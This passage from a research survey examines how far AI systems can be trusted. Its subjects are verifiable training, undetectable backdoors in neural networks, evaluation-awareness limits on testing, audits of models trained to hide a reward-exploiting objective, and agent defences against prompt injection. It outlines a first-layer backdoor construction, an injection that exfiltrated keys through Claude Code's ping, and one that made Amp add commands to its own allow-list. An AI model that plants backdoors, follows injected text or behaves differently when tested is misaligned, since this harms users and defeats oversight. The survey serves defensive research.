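People also can't understand a model's weights by inspecting them, as they can with training scripts (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*). *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) examines models whose developers release the training data and training code along with the weights, which doesn't fully solve this problem. Reviewers can connect a line of ordinary source code to what the program does, but they can't do this with weights, and the training data is far too large to read closely. A dishonest developer could therefore use poisoned documents, perhaps only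 a few, to plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen in advance.

Most users cannot rebuild a model from its data to verify it. Retraining costs about as much as the original training and normally produces slightly different weights. A fingerprint of the weights shows that a user has the file the developer published, but not how the developer produced it.

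A trained model is also harder to repair than verified software such as seL4, whose developers can change a few lines and run the proofs again. Zingg and colleagues report that light retraining does not reliably remove faults from a model and sometimes only hides them better.

### Proofs about small networks

Researchers can prove that a neural network has a given property if the network is small and the property is precise. The best-known example is *Reluplex* (2017), in which Guy Katz and colleagues tested a proof method on an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system used 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Each network took five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and output one of five instructions, such as "strong left" or "no action". For example, the researchers checked whether a network could ever output "no action" when another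 aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed.

Each neuron in these networks outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Once we fix which case applies to each neuron, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which a solver can handle. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by splitting a neuron into its two cases only when it has to. It proved several properties and found an input on which a network violated one property.

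Later tools handle much larger networks, mostly to prove local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular picture don't change the network's answer. These are real proofs about trained weights. They are possible because a condition such as "straight ahead and approaching" can be written as a range of numbers. Faster solvers won't extend them to "a request for help with a crime", which can't be written that way.

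### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want an AI system to come with a quantitative guarantee, which takes three components to produce:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a sound upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

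The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but it need not describe everything. Where an exact description isn't feasible, it should include too many possibilities rather than too few.

For an insulin pump controller, the world model would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to food and insulin, and the specification might require the sugar level to stay above a dangerous low with probability 0.9999. Somebody could prove that the controller meets this requirement, but if the world model assumes that patients always eat the meals they enter into the device, the proof covers only patients who do. The world model and the specification become trusted components because an error in either can let a dangerous pump pass verification.

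Supporters can fairly answer that it is better to trust a world model and a specification than a billion weights. Doctors can read and debate a model of blood sugar, and a designer can require that the guarantee hold across several rival models. I think this answer works for an insulin pump but is much weaker for a general assistant, whose effects depend on what people do after reading its replies. A cautious world model of human readers would include so many possibilities that the verifier could approve almost nothing, while a less cautious one could leave out the harmful reaction. McLean's System Z also showed that a system can fully satisfy a bad specification.

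The verifier is the component closest to existing practice, since proof checkers already work and AI systems increasingly write proofs for them. The guarantee itself is still missing for language models. According to Zingg and colleagues (October 2026), users of a fully open model can at best verify that its developer trained it to avoid harmful output, but they can't be certain that it will never produce any.

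### Tying weights to training data

Verifiable training aims only to show that particular weights came from particular data and code. It is the equivalent of a reproducible build, and it has progressed a good deal in the past year.

The first obstacle is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time and ends with 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs) add long lists of numbers in parallel, and different models of GPU group them differently, so the same training code produces slightly different weights on different machines.

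Early methods accepted the differences and looked for larger signs of dishonesty. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) had the trainer hand over the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. A model does unusually well on text it has just trained on, so an auditor can test each checkpoint on a sample of the text that supposedly came just before it. A made-up checkpoint won't show the effect. They also derived the starting weights and the order of the data from a fingerprint of the data, so that a trainer couldn't choose either to support a false account of the training.

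These tests need little computing, but they miss small additions of undeclared data, and Choi and colleagues say the tests can't yet detect an inserted backdoor. Repeating the whole training run would catch more, but they point out that a government doing this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all the AI developers together.

In *Pots*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) test for backdoors directly. At every training step, as it happens, their auditor recomputes only the last layers and measures how far the resulting weights are from the trainer's. They report reliable detection when at least 10% of the examples in a step are poisoned. An attacker who needs only a few documents in the entire run can stay far below that threshold.

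The strictest method removes the rounding differences altogether. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a model with 1.61 billion weights using software that adds numbers in the same order on every kind of hardware. They published the data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a fingerprint for every step. To audit a step, someone with a single ordinary computer does the following:

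1. Load the weights as they stood before the step.
2. Work through the batch of data that the original 48 GPUs shared, doing each GPU's part in turn.
3. Combine the results in the published order and update the weights.
4. Compare the fingerprint of the new weights with the published one, which must match exactly.

The training took nearly 28 days on those 48 GPUs, which would be more than three and a half years on a single GPU, so Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing the steps among many auditors. The auditors would have to cover the steps thoroughly, because the run has roughly 85,000 of them at the main batch size. If the trainer cheated at one step and the auditors replayed 850 at random, they would have a 1% chance of finding it.

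A design that takes less computation is to record the training run and check parts of it. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that computes a quick fingerprint of the weights at every update and adds it to a signed chain of records. The system replays a small random sample of steps to confirm that the trainer followed the declared procedure. If it replayed 1% of steps, a trainer who cheated at 500 of them would escape the replays less than 1% of the time, but a trainer who cheated once would escape 99% of the time. The checker can replay a larger share of steps, but this takes more computation.

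The practical version also depends on a scrambled program that runs on the trainer's own machine and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge the program's behaviour, extract its code or change it unnoticed. This is a strong assumption, because the trainer controls the machine. Liu and Sharma also describe a slower cryptographic alternative that doesn't need this assumption.

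Cryptography could in principle verify all of a model's training. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing the secret data used in it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is poorly suited to such proofs because it is long, often random, and far more complex than running a finished model. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid this difficulty by proving less. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then picks test sequences, and the proof covers certain operations on those sequences. The work required doesn't grow with the length of training, because the method doesn't retrace the training.

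The remaining option is to train inside protected hardware and have the processor sign a report of the code, the data and the resulting weights. *PAL\*M* (2026) extends such reports to systems that combine ordinary processors with GPUs. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) argues that modern models are too large to train within the protected part of a machine, and proposes training them outside it and recomputing selected pieces inside when a customer asks.

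| Method | Largest models tested | Cost | What a user still relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion weights | About 1.3% of training for the new tests, plus some retraining | Nobody adding data in small amounts |
| Last-layer checks (Seddik and colleagues) | 1.5 billion | About 30% of training | Attacks being large enough to see |
| Exact replay (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.61 billion | About 5 times normal training, plus the audits | The arithmetic library, and auditors covering every step |
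| Recorded runs (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion | Up to 1.19 times normal training time | A signing program that the trainer can't forge |
| Partial cryptographic proof (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion | 131 seconds to prove the covered operations | The trainer's word about the data |
| Signed hardware reports | Small models and light retraining | Varies | The chip maker, its keys and its chips |

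None of these methods has been used on the largest commercial models. Zingg and colleagues conclude that users of those models still have to trust someone's account of the training, though signed hardware reports could let them trust the chip maker's account instead of the developer's. Trusting the chip maker also carries risk, since the TEE.fail attack recovered signing keys from protected processors. Exact replay relies on a proprietary arithmetic library owned by Gensyn, the company that trained the model. If auditors all use that library, a fault in it could recur in every audit.

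### Traits that the training data doesn't show

Exact replay would expose undeclared data, which is a large improvement, but it doesn't make the declared data safe. Donaghy and colleagues say their method doesn't remove biases from the model. An auditor could confirm all 85,000 steps and still miss a poisoned document in the published data.

Some influences on a model can't be found by reading its training data. In a 2025 study, published in *Nature* in 2026, Alex Cloud and colleagues told one model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists so that only numbers remained, then trained a second model on them. When they asked the second model for its favourite animal, it named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with about 12% before the training. They got similar results with harmful tendencies.

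The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. If both start from the same weights, a small enough training step on anything the teacher produces, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights in a direction that makes it more like the teacher. The numbers therefore carry traces of the teacher's weights that only a closely related model picks up, rather than a code for "owl" that a better filter could remove.

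As with Thompson's compiler, a person could read all the material that went into the new version without finding the trait. This matters because developers now train models on much text that other models wrote. Zingg and colleagues note that the later training data for NVIDIA's Nemotron models in mathematics and coding consists largely of such text, and that a "fully transparent" model can therefore inherit behaviour from a model that isn't transparent. A developer can limit the risk by recording which model wrote each file and avoiding files from models closely related to the one being trained. Reading the data can't replace this check on its origin.

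### Backdoors that inspection can't find

If the data can't settle the question, an auditor might study the weights, but there are proven limits to that too. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir began proving such limits in 2022. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), the four showed that undetectable backdoors are possible when auditors can only send inputs and read outputs, as long as one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

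The 2022 results were narrower for auditors who can see every weight. They covered only networks with a single hidden layer, and an auditor with unlimited computing power could still have detected the tampering. In one of the two constructions, an outsider could find stronger deceptive inputs than the backdoor's owner could.

The 2026 result covers deep networks and holds against any auditor. It concerns networks whose first layer multiplies the input, a list of *n* whole numbers called *x*, by a table *A* with only *m* rows, where *m* is much smaller than *n*. An honest trainer fills *A* with random numbers from a normal distribution and never changes them. A dishonest one works like this:

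1. Choose a secret list *z* of *n* entries, each +1 or −1.
2. Draw each row of *A* at random, but so that multiplying the row by *z* gives almost zero.
3. Train the other layers in the usual way.

Because *Az* is almost zero, *A*(*x* + *z*) is almost equal to *Ax*. The trainer can therefore add *z* to any input to get a quite different input for which the network gives nearly the same output. In a test on pictures of clothing, Bogdanov and colleagues altered an image of an ankle boot, and the network mapped it far closer to the original than it mapped another boot. Someone could use such pairs to fool a system that decides whether two images match.

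Tampering is hard to detect because the honest and dishonest procedures produce almost the same distribution of networks. The total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the most that any test's chance of raising an alarm can differ between them, is about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. This result requires no assumption about anyone's computing power.

The second claim is that only the trainer can exploit the weakness. The trainer's advantage over outsiders grows roughly as 2^(*n*/*m*) if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. New encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers rely on the same assumption.

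If *n* is 10,000 and *m* is 100, the trainer's advantage is enormous, since 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰. But √(*m*/*n*) is 0.1, so the theorem still allows a test that does noticeably better than guessing. Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient test of about that strength exists. "Undetectable" refers to the limit as the first layer compresses its input more and more.

The theorem doesn't show that anyone has planted such a backdoor in a language model, or that this method would work on one. It requires an untrained first layer, but ordinary language models train theirs. It also requires that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, which designers of language models don't usually ensure. The backdoor makes different inputs look alike, which is very different from making a model write bad code on a certain date.

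The attack also has a fairly simple remedy. The dishonest trainer differs from the honest one only in how they draw the first layer's random numbers. If an outside procedure fixed those numbers, as in the scheme that derives them from a fingerprint of the data, the trainer could not build *A* around *z*. Zingg and colleagues also cite a proof that a wrapper around a model can remove some backdoors without anyone detecting them first. The theorem does rule out, for this class of networks, a general tool for certifying from the weights that there is no backdoor.

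### How much testing can show

Testers can observe a model's behavior without examining its weights. If a model fails on each request independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When no failures are seen, the 95% upper confidence bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 0.05. For small *p*, that bound is about −ln(0.05)/*n*, or roughly 3/*n*.

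If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, that supports a claim that it fails less than 1% of the time. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in a million takes about three million such trials. If each trial is a ten-minute task, that is 57 years of running time, although a company can run many copies at once. A service that handles 100 million requests a day could still have 100 failures daily without contradicting those results. Butler and Finelli objected that testing would take too long to establish the very low failure rates required of aircraft software, and their objection applies here too.

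The bound also assumes that someone notices every failure and that the trials resemble real use. Backdoors violate the second assumption. If the trigger is a particular string of six words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁴ possible strings, so random testing has practically no chance of finding it. The bound on the average failure rate may still be correct, but it doesn't protect against someone who knows the trigger.

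A model that responds differently to tests is a worse problem, because it invalidates the bound for ordinary users as well. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues tested whether models could tell test transcripts from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a human comparison group scored 0.92 and the best model scored 0.83, though much stronger models have come out since.

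Suppose a model recognises a fraction *r* of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other *n*(1 − *r*) trials are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, so the bound becomes 3/(*n*(1 − *r*)). If *r* is 0.99, three million clean trials count as only 30,000, and the bound loosens from one in a million to one in 10,000. If *r* is 1, there is no bound. Testers don't know *r*, and it would be hard to estimate if the model hid what it recognises.

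A model can behave differently in tests without scheming. Test questions tend to be tidy and self-contained, and the model may have learned to be more careful with tidy questions. Either way, the remedy is to build tests from real use, for instance by replaying past customer requests. This works reasonably well for a chatbot. It is much harder for a system that sends payments or changes files, because a trial with real consequences is no longer a test, and the model may recognise when the consequences aren't real.

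### Audits of models with planted objectives

The alternative to counting failures is to investigate, as a tiger team does. Researchers can test investigators by planting a fault and seeing who finds it, as Samuel Marks and colleagues did at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

Researchers trained a model to seek high scores from the automatic scorer that developers use in training, even by exploiting the scorer's errors. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed quirks of such scorers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they rewarded it for exploiting some of the quirks. The model also exploited others that it had only read about, and it didn't admit to its goal when asked.

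Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model, without knowing how it had been trained. Three of the teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, prompted the model to reveal the objective, and used a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into components people can label. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not find the objective.

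Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, but AI agents can repeat an audit many times. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken and colleagues gave an AI agent the same model to audit. A single investigation found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%.

*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, widened the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as a secret loyalty to one country. Their AI investigator did best with tools that only send messages to the model, and tools for reading the network's internals helped less than tests of those tools alone had suggested. That seems to conflict with the failure of the fourth team in 2025. I don't think this proves that access to the weights is unnecessary, since the investigator may just have been bad at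 using the harder tools. Behaviours planted using invented documents were also much easier to find than those planted using examples of the behaviour itself.

The last finding affects how far the 2025 result generalizes. Marks and colleagues had put their model's objective into its training data in plain English, so a team could find it by searching the data. An objective that arose by accident, or came from another model through lists of numbers, would leave no such text. The auditors also knew they were in an exercise, whereas an auditor of a commercial model has to be able to report that nothing is wrong. To measure how often that report is right, researchers would need to include models with no planted fault and count the false alarms too.

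## Keeping the AI model outside the trusted part

Rushby's encryption device contained a component called red, whose software was too large to verify, so he arranged the other parts to limit the harm red could do if it were hostile. Many security researchers want to treat language models the same way. The model may read, plan and propose actions, but small conventional programs control which ones go ahead. If those programs work, nobody has to show that the model is trustworthy.

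Proposals to keep the model outside the trusted part mainly concern AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools, such as programs that send email or edit files. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes a design called Trinity, whose trusted computing base consists of a parser, a policy engine, an information-flow checker, tool adapters and an audit log. Developers have to build all five without using a language model.

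### A check that is right 99% of the time

The alternative is to rely on the model to refuse forbidden actions. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) object that this makes the trusted computing base probabilistic. They ask whether anyone could build memory protection on a no-execute bit, the hardware feature that stops a processor from running data as code, if it worked only some of the time. They also give the example of a reference monitor that refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, which leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit.

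An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can do better by learning from their failures. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier called PIGuard that had blocked every attack in a fixed set. After a language model rewrote the attacks, using only feedback about which ones had worked, 28% succeeded.

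Christodorescu and colleagues add that nobody can prove a model will always enforce a policy, and they suspect that provable defences can't be built on one. A check that works 99% of the time can still reduce the number of attacks that reach other defences, but their argument is a reason not to make it the only defence. Hardware fails occasionally too, but attackers usually can't make it fail just by rewording a message, as they can with a model.

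### One request through CaMeL

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text that a model will read, such as an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the model receives the user's request and the outside text in a single stream, and that no known method reliably makes it obey only the user's request.

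CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, separates the two by using two models. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting, and says that the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. The planning model sees this request but never sees the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which might look like this:

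```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
address  = ask_reader("Find Bob's email address", notes)
name     = ask_reader("Find the document Bob wants", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

A conventional program, the interpreter, runs these lines. For the second and third lines, it passes the notes to a quarantined model, which extracts the address and the document's name. The quarantined model can't call tools. The interpreter stores the quarantined model's answers as variables, and the planning model doesn't receive their contents.

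The interpreter also attaches labels to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. A value derived from others keeps a record of their origins. For this request, the labels might be:

| Value | Origin | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | A file that several people can edit | People at the meeting |
| Address | The notes, through the quarantined model | People at the meeting |
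| Document | The company's drive, using a name from the notes | People with access to the file |

The interpreter checks the policies just before it calls a tool. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes each policy as a function that takes the proposed call, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason. For the email to Bob, the policy might require that the recipient be trusted and allowed to read the attachment. If Bob's address is among the user's known contacts, the interpreter sends the email. Otherwise it can ask the user.

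If an attacker has edited the notes to give a false address for Bob, the quarantined model may well return it. But the program still has the same five lines, and the address fails the check because it comes from the notes and isn't a known contact. Willison's earlier two-model design, from 2023, lacked the labels and would have sent the document to the attacker.

If the attacker instead changes the document's name to that of a salary file, the recipient is still Bob, and only the rule on who may read the file can stop the email. If Bob is allowed to read it, he gets the wrong document, which is a mistake but not a leak.

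CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check on the whole program before it starts. Their tool converts the program into a finite-state machine and searches it for any path that breaks a rule, for example by cutting a computer off from the network without the incident team's approval. If the tool finds such a path, it sends it to the planning model, which tries to repair the program.

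### Security and task success

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIDES, a similar design from Microsoft. Its planning model works one step at a time and can see the result of each tool call, unless the result is less trusted than what the model has already read. FIDES stores those results in variables. The model may open a variable, but FIDES then treats the model's later decisions as untrusted and blocks many of the actions it might propose.

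They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack and, from separate runs, the number of attacks that succeeded. Every agent used OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
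| Basic, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The policy checks provided the security, since they stopped the attacks even for the basic agent. They also made the agent less useful, but hiding untrusted text in variables recovered some of the lost usefulness, and a better model recovered more. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

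The counts of zero successful attacks depend partly on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successful attacks on FIDES with checks, but Costa and colleagues inspected and discounted them. They didn't count attacks that only changed the wording of a text, or actions that the policy allowed.

CaMeL's figures vary more between sources. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, say it completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks, but their reference for this figure is to a different paper. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of other agents.

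Results from 2026 are less favourable. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a competing design, reports a rerun in which none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The rerun used an adapted version of CaMeL's code, so the comparison with the original result isn't exact. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) also found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its success rate on the banking tasks.

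The 629 attacks came from a fixed set, and Ma and colleagues found that fixed sets often make defences look stronger than they are. If the attacks had been a random sample of those CaMeL would face, the result would put its failure rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. The better argument for CaMeL is that injected text can't change the program's steps. This also holds for untested attacks, provided that the parts CaMeL relies on work.

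### What the designs still trust

A policy can permit something harmful by mistake. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) assumes that the policy matches what the user wants, and it does not cover unsafe actions that the policy allows. Christodorescu and colleagues describe such a mistake in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but not before running "ping", which tests a network connection. An attacker hid instructions in a code file telling the agent to read secret keys and ping a site name that contained them. Looking up that name sent the keys to the attacker's server.

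A model may also write part of the policy. In Nikolaou and colleagues' system, a model can turn the user's request into extra rules for the task. Conventional software rejects malformed rules, but if the model leaves out a requirement, the checker has no rule for it.

Labels matter as much as the policy, and FIDES had unusually good ones. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use. They also used an email's sender and recipients to infer who could read it, although someone may have shared it more widely.

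The interpreter has to carry the labels through every operation, and Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes fails to. Suppose a program must not reveal whether an account balance is above some threshold:

1. It sets two variables, A and B, to true.
2. If the balance is above the threshold, it sets A to false.
3. If A is true, it sets B to false.
4. If B is true, it sends an email.

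When the balance is high, the program skips the assignment in step 3, so B stays true. CaMeL labels a variable as secret only when the program assigns it a value that depends on a secret, so CaMeL still treats B as public and allows the email. The email's arrival reveals that the balance is high.

CaMeL's interpreter also runs inside an ordinary Python loop that retries blocked programs and doesn't track labels. Each attempt can leak one bit of a secret through whether the policy blocks it, so repeated attempts can leak the whole secret. In response, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and proved a form of noninterference for it in Lean. An agent written in this language resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs on the banking tasks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off.

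The agent must not be able to change any of this machinery. Amp, a programming agent from Sourcegraph, could edit its own settings file. Christodorescu and colleagues describe how injected text made Amp add commands to the list of those it could run without asking. Amp's check failed Anderson's first requirement for a reference monitor, that it be tamper-proof.

Finally, CaMeL and FIDES assume that the user's request is honest. Tallam and Miller point out that an attacker can persuade someone to enter a harmful prompt. A user might, for example, paste text from a web page without reading it all. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting an agent's memory, addresses this by distinguishing typed text from pasted text. The channel that tells them apart then becomes part of PerMIT's trusted computing base.

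### Human approval

When a rule blocks an action, most of these designs can ask a person, who then becomes a trusted component. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that earlier tests were unfair to agents such as FIDES. The tests required protected agents to finish without help and compared them with unprotected agents that would in practice ask for approval before many actions. Kolluri and colleagues instead counted the approvals each agent would need.

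Prudentia, an agent built on top of FIDES, gives its planning model information about the labels and rules so that the model can look for plans that need fewer approvals. On AgentDojo, Prudentia reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES.

Prudentia needs fewer approvals partly because it can ask people to approve data instead of actions. Suppose an email contains a to-do list of ten items, each of which requires a restricted action. FIDES would ask for approval ten times, but Prudentia can ask the user once to mark the whole email as trusted. This is convenient if the user reads the email carefully. But if an attacker has added an eleventh item and the user misses it, the approval lets the agent carry out that item too.

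Kolluri and colleagues counted these requests in runs without attacks and had no people review them. They assumed that a person would approve each request when the agent completed the task. Their results therefore show how often agents would interrupt people, but not how often people would catch an attack.

The evidence on how carefully people review approval requests is mostly anecdotal. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge the danger of user fatigue, in which people who receive constant requests start approving everything. Willison notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged. People can also switch the requests off. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack in which a support ticket made the code editor Cursor leak secrets, but only if the developer had disabled human approval. These cases don't show how often approval fails.

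A human reviewer is also a probabilistic check. One who catches 95% of harmful requests does worse than the monitor that Christodorescu and colleagues rejected, which would catch 99%. The remaining advantage is that the reviewer sees only the actions that the rules couldn't settle, and so should be able to give each one more attention, though nobody has shown how large this effect is for AI agents.

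### Whether the model is really outside

Researchers disagree about which components belong in the trusted part. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, puts the model's weights and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) inside the trusted computing base, but it also calls the model an untrusted code generator whose output needs checking before it runs.

*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) puts all language models outside the trusted base. *Faramesh* (2026) does too, and also excludes privileged human operators, whereas *Agent libOS* (2026) counts the operator as trusted whenever the system accepts that person's approval. *AgentKernel* (2026) includes two model-based classifiers in its trusted base, one for incoming text and one for proposed actions. The paper lists their inclusion as a limitation and leaves open whether conventional checks could replace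 the action classifier.

A system can still depend on a component that is left off its list of trusted components, as *AGATE* (2026) points out about the software surrounding an agent. In *Kairos* (2026), for example, a monitor checks everything that leaves the agent's isolated environment except its traffic with the model's provider. *Kairos* officially treats the model as untrusted but assumes the provider won't collude with an attacker. A user can avoid that assumption by running the model inside the isolated environment.

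One way to settle such cases, based on the definition of a trusted component, is to ask what would happen if the model turned hostile. In CaMeL, a hostile quarantined model could return a false address for Bob, but its answer would be labelled untrusted. A hostile planning model could write the attacker's address directly into the program. Under the labelling rules that Nikolaou and colleagues describe, a value written there counts as trusted, so a rule that checks only whether the recipient is trusted would allow the email. A second rule on who may read the document might still block it.

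The planning model is therefore a trusted component for the first rule. Costa et al. and Kolluri et al. both list it as trusted. Their designs protect it from instructions in outside text, but not from a backdoor in its own weights, which audits can't yet rule out.

To keep the planning model entirely outside the trusted part, a designer needs rules that hold whatever the model proposes. "Never email anyone outside the company" is such a rule, because conventional software can check it without knowing what the user asked for. A hostile model could still email the wrong colleague. "Send the document only to the person the user meant" would prevent that, but someone or something has to interpret the user's request to enforce it.

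### Decisions that need judgement

Some requests also make the agent's actions depend on text that the model hasn't read yet, as when a user asks it to do whatever is on a to-do list. The agent can't ignore all instructions in that text, because it must follow some of them to complete the task. Costa and colleagues found that the right steps depended on such text in 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, but in about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the choice of action open.

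FIDES can reduce the risk by limiting the answers the quarantined model can give. For example, the model can answer only yes or no when asked whether an email contains a meeting request, which is too little to carry an attacker's instructions to the planning model. But even a yes-or-no answer can do harm if the agent acts on it. If the agent pays an invoice whenever the model answers that it is genuine, an attacker who controls the answer can decide whether the agent pays.

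Suppose a user asks an agent to email a customer a summary of a confidential incident report. The summary inherits the report's label, so the rules block the email even if the summary contains nothing sensitive. As with the ACCAT Guard, somebody has to read the text and decide whether to release it.

Kolluri and colleagues considered letting users lower the confidentiality of data but decided against it, because whether a release is appropriate depends so much on the situation. Prudentia instead requires a person to approve each email. This works if there are few summaries, but a company that sends thousands a day will be tempted to use a model instead of a person. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* allows for this by letting some policies depend on classifiers that estimate how sensitive a text is. Its conventional software enforces their output without checking whether it is correct. Costa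 and colleagues likewise warn that relabelling data based on a model's output can weaken the guarantees.

A model that approves summaries for release is a trusted subject, because it can send information to readers whom the ordinary rules exclude, and if it wrongly approves a summary, information leaks. The designer can still limit its privilege, for example by letting it release only short summaries of incident reports, and only to the customer concerned. Conventional software can enforce those limits, but the model decides whether to release each summary.

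## Relying on AI monitors that are only partly verified

Some decisions, such as whether to release each of thousands of summaries a day, are too numerous for people to make and too subtle for fixed rules. One option is an AI monitor, a model that reviews what another AI system does and flags or blocks some of it. Its users have only partial evidence that it works, such as its record on test cases. Supporters accept this limitation because the realistic alternative is often a human reviewer who sees only a tiny sample.

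In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which reports figures that Anthropic published in September. The company analysed more than 1 billion decisions that its agents made that month. Reviewing a billion decisions at ten seconds each would take about 2.8 million hours, or a month of full-time work for some 17,000 people.

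An automated monitor checked every action before it ran, usually within seconds, and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system examined the agents' activity afterwards. Each week it flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts for further automated review and passed about 50 of them to people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that one or two transcripts per 1,000 were flagged, which implies that the agents produced 50 to 100 million a week. The system therefore sent people at most about one transcript in a million.

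Code review has the same difficulty. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the slowest step as Anthropic's Claude models write more of the company's code.

### The case for AI monitors

The best argument for an AI monitor is that reviewing an action is often easier than performing it. Finding an unknown flaw in a program can take days, but a reviewer can see from a single command that an agent is uploading a file of passwords. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) notes that supervision by AI has shown promise on tasks where a solution is easier to check than to produce. The argument is weaker for actions that are harder to review. For example, deciding whether a long change to a program contains a deliberate flaw may be as hard as writing the change.

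Developers can also test a monitor without understanding its weights, by planting known bad actions among harmless ones and counting how many the monitor flags. A monitor's job is narrower than an agent's, which makes it easier to build tests that resemble the real work.

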